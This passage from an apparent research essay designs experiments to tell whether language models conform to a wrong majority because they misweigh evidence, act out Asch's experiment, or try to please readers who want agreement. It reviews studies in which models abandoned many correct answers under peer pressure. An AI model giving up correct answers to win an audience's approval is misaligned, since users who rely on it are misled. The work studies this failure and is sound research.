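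No single row separates all four explanations. For example, a model with a learned habit agrees more when the readers want agreement, but so does a model that plays a cautious colleague. If the readers matter only when the prompt names Asch's experiment, the model is probably acting out the experiment. If they matter just as much in ordinary work, that explanation is much weaker, although the model could still be playing a colleague. The ordinary prompts should therefore give the model no name, job or performance review.

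If a model habitually agreed with instruments as well as people, and did so even in private replies, these tests could not distinguish that habit from a mistake in weighing evidence.

### Random peers and matched instruments

A model that follows people who answered at random is weighing their answers incorrectly, but its conformity may not be normative. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) shows why the random-peer test needs a comparison with instruments. Hu and Qu had six small open models answer multiple-choice questions. They then showed each model six identical lines, with no speaker named, giving the wrong answer it had found most plausible, and asked again.

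The models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers when the lines were not attributed to anyone, and 10.3 per cent when the researchers only asked the models to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4 per cent, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent. Most of what would normally count as conformity in these models therefore did not depend on the presence of a group.

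Hu and Qu plausibly suggest that the models treated the repeated answer as evidence, but a model could also take an unexplained answer in its prompt as a hint about what to reply. When the researchers presented the answer as part of a corrupted log, the models still abandoned 67.7 per cent of their correct answers. This makes it less likely that the models inferred a hidden speaker, but a log that keeps repeating one answer may still look like a hint.

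In a smaller test with two of the models, the researchers kept the six lines and changed only a short description of their source. The models gave up 91.5 per cent of their correct answers when the source was described as a person, 85.3 per cent when it was described as a database, and 52 per cent when the lines were described as an unrelated random string. Even text described as meaningless had a large effect, which would look like a response to people if an experimenter tested only random peers.

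The proposed design therefore compares five people who had to give a randomly chosen answer with five programs that had to do the same. If a model follows both equally often, the answer's presence in the prompt is enough to explain the result. If it follows the people more often, a social explanation could account for the difference.

Repeating the comparison at 60 and 70 per cent accuracy tests whether a model gives people's answers extra weight when those answers are informative. Mahmoodi and colleagues matched human and computer partners in the same way.

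### One equation for all the comparisons

The experimenter can estimate most of these effects together with a regression:

log-odds of the majority's answer = a + b × solo + c × evidence + d × people + e × audience

"Solo" is the log-odds of the same answer when the model answers alone, so it is negative if the model prefers the other option. "Evidence" is the correct weight from the table of descriptions. "People" is 1 for people and 0 for instruments. "Audience" is 1 if the people will read the reply and want agreement, and 0 if only the grader will read it. Readers who want independent answers need a separate term, which is omitted here for simplicity.

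- **a** is the pull of any answer in the prompt, even a random one from an instrument. It should be 0.
- **b** is the share of its initial preference that the model keeps. It should be 1, but was well below that in Kawada and Kellis' arithmetic tests.
- **c** is the weight the model gives to evidence. It should be 1. A model with a value of 0 ignores how good the evidence is, and one with a value of 2 gives it twice the weight it deserves.
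- **d** is the extra pull of people over instruments with the same stated accuracy. It should be 0.
- **e** is the extra pull when those people will read the reply and want agreement. It measures normative influence in the functional sense, and should also be 0.

The experimenter fits the equation separately to the ordinary prompts and to those that name Asch's experiment. Coefficients that differ greatly between the two suggest that the model is acting out the experiment. Adding an evidence × audience term would show whether the audience changes how much the evidence affects the answer.

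Miscalibrated confidence would distort the results. If an experimenter left out the division by 3.3 that Kumaran and colleagues applied to Gemma's scores, b would stay about the same, because both the solo and the final log-odds would be inflated. But c, d and e would be 3.3 times too large, and a model that weighed evidence perfectly would seem to give it more than triple the correct weight.

Noise in the measurements of solo confidence also makes b look smaller than it is. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how closely a model's expressed confidence in a proposition follows the user's implied stance, and gives each proposition its own intercept so that differences between propositions are not mistaken for deference. In the proposed design, an intercept for each question would replace both a and the solo term. The experimenter could then estimate c, d and e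 without the solo measurements, and would need the original equation only for a and b.

### Two models with the same conformity rate

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each choose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time when they see no one else's answer. An experimenter then shows both models the same wrong answer from five people and records how often each adopts it.

| Description of the five sources and the readers | Model A | Model B |
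|---|---|---|
| People, independent, 60% accurate, who will read the reply and want agreement | 46% | 46% |
| The same people, with a private reply | 46% | 10% |
| People with a random answer, who will read the reply and want agreement | 10% | 46% |
| People, independent, 70% accurate, with a private reply | 88% | 10% |
| Instruments, independent, 60% accurate, with a private reply | 46% | 10% |

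Model A weighs evidence correctly, so in the regression b and c are 1 and the other coefficients are 0. Model B ignores the evidence and agrees when agreement is welcome, so c is 0 and e is 2.03. In the first row, the five answers are worth 2.03 as evidence, so they affect A exactly as much as the readers' wish for agreement affects B.

The two models would also match each other on both harder and easier questions in the first condition, so no amount of data from that prompt could separate them. Making the reply private separates them, and so does making the answers random.

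A third model could reach 46 per cent in the first row by weighing evidence wrongly. It might keep only half its initial preference and give the five answers 46 per cent of their proper weight. Its rate would stay at 46 per cent if its reply were private or if the answers came from instruments. But it would adopt a random answer 25 per cent of the time, whether people or instruments gave it, because its initial preference would be weaker.

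### Safeguards

Experimenters should use many questions instead of repeating a few. Suppose the conformity rate averages 50 per cent but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. Asking ten questions 100 times each would give an estimate with a standard error of almost 10 points. Asking 500 questions twice each would take the same number of queries and reduce the standard error to about 2 points. Repeating two prompts, as in Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, cannot provide this precision.

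The analysis also has to treat answers to the same question as related. To do this, Bajaj and Tiganj clustered their standard errors by question, and Hu and Qu gave each question, dataset and model its own intercept.

Each question should appear once with the majority's answer as option A and once with it as option B, because models can favour an option for its position. Every description needs several wordings, because wording can also affect the answers. Hu and Qu cite Brucks and Toubia's conclusion that there is "no neutral prompt", and their own results illustrate it. On questions where the models were less certain, labelling each speaker "Expert" raised the rate of abandoned answers by 1.9 points, and introducing the speakers as a panel of expert professors raised it by another 8.8 points.

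Shapira and colleagues stated a source's reliability in three ways, including as an accuracy rate and as its record on comparable questions. In their audience test, they used arbitrary codes for the two kinds of reader and swapped the codes' meanings between prompts, so that a reaction to the code itself could not be mistaken for a reaction to the reader.

They also checked that models could identify who would read the reply. They asked directly, and they had models choose between an option that earned points only if the user received the reply and one that earned a fixed number of points either way. A similar check for reliability could have the model bet on whether a source's next answer will be right. A direct question is not enough, because a model can identify the better source when asked and still hardly use that information, as GPT-5.4 did.

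However, the experimenter should not tell the model how to weigh the answers, because the test would then measure obedience. Shao and colleagues instructed models to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 problems where the errors in a source's reports were independent, and their estimates became less accurate.

The tests should include trials in which the majority is right. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models answers from six simulated peers. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its correct answers when all six peers were wrong, and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers when all six were right. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 18.4 and 5 per cent. Gemma rarely corrected its answers even when the peers were right, so a test with only wrong majorities would make it look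 like the better judge.

Averaged over four models, six wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent, while six correct peers raised the rate of helpful changes from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, though they acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Their baseline also exaggerates the contrast. In it, three peers gave the correct answer and three gave different wrong answers, so it already favoured the correct answer, and switching to six wrong peers was a bigger change than switching to six correct ones. Comparing each majority with the model's solo answer avoids this problem.

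### What existing studies have covered

Several studies have varied the strength of the evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* comes close to the proposed regression, but it doesn't include random or copied answers or vary the audience. Shao and colleagues test copied and partly dependent reports, but they use abstract problems where the model has no answer of its own to give up.

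Fewer studies use sources that answer at random. The lowest accuracy Shapira and colleagues stated was 20 per cent, but their questions have up to ten options, so a source that accurate can be right twice as often as a random guess. Kumaran and colleagues include an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy on two-option questions, and their prompt explains that this is chance level. However, they tested a single AI adviser instead of a group. They also told the model that the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset, so the model could reasonably give the adviser's agreement less weight because the two might share errors.

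*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* comes closest to a matched-instrument test in language models by comparing human and AI advisers. Models gave the two nearly equal weight, but a model might treat AI advisers as colleagues too, so the result does not show how it would treat an instrument such as a thermometer. Shapira and colleagues, as well as Kawada and Kellis, compared users with tools, which are clearer examples of instruments, but did not state that the users and tools were equally accurate.

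Bito and colleagues varied the audience for a vote with no correct answer. Shapira and colleagues varied it for factual questions, but they told the models in both conditions that only correctness would affect their scores. This instruction made the test cleaner in one respect, but it may have removed the pressure that an audience would otherwise exert. Their finding that the audience made little difference is therefore weaker evidence of how models respond to a reader who openly wants agreement.

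None of these studies combines factual questions, a unanimous majority of known reliability, and readers who want agreement. The most useful missing test would tell the model that everyone in the majority had to give a random answer, and that they will read its reply and hope it agrees with them. This would give the model a social reason to agree but no evidence that the majority is right.

### Two objections

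An audience can itself provide evidence. If a model treated the readers' interest as a sign that they had answered carefully, e would include some informational influence.

The random version largely avoids this, because care can't improve an answer that a computer chose. For the other versions, the experimenter can state in the prompt that the five people answered before anyone decided who would read the reply. The experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to estimate how accurate the five people would be under each description. If the estimates change with the audience, the experimenter can use them instead of the stated figures to calculate the evidence term.

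An audience might also make the model think harder about the question. Prompts that mention the readers but list no one else's answers would show whether the audience alone changes the model's accuracy.

The other objection is that a model may not accept the stated reliabilities, which could explain the extra weight given to legal experts in the cascade task. More plausible figures would help, and so would showing the model each source's earlier answers, although a long record could distract it. The model's own accuracy estimates also show how far it accepted the stated figures.

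Disbelief is a bigger problem for d than for e. A model that takes five people to be 80 per cent accurate instead of 70 should do so whether its reply is private or public, so the error cancels out in e, which compares audiences. It does not cancel out in d, which compares people with instruments, because the model may accept a program's stated accuracy and doubt a person's. A positive d is therefore most convincing when a computer picks the answers at random. The model then has no reason to think that the people's answer is better than the programs', unless it doubts that the computer picked them.
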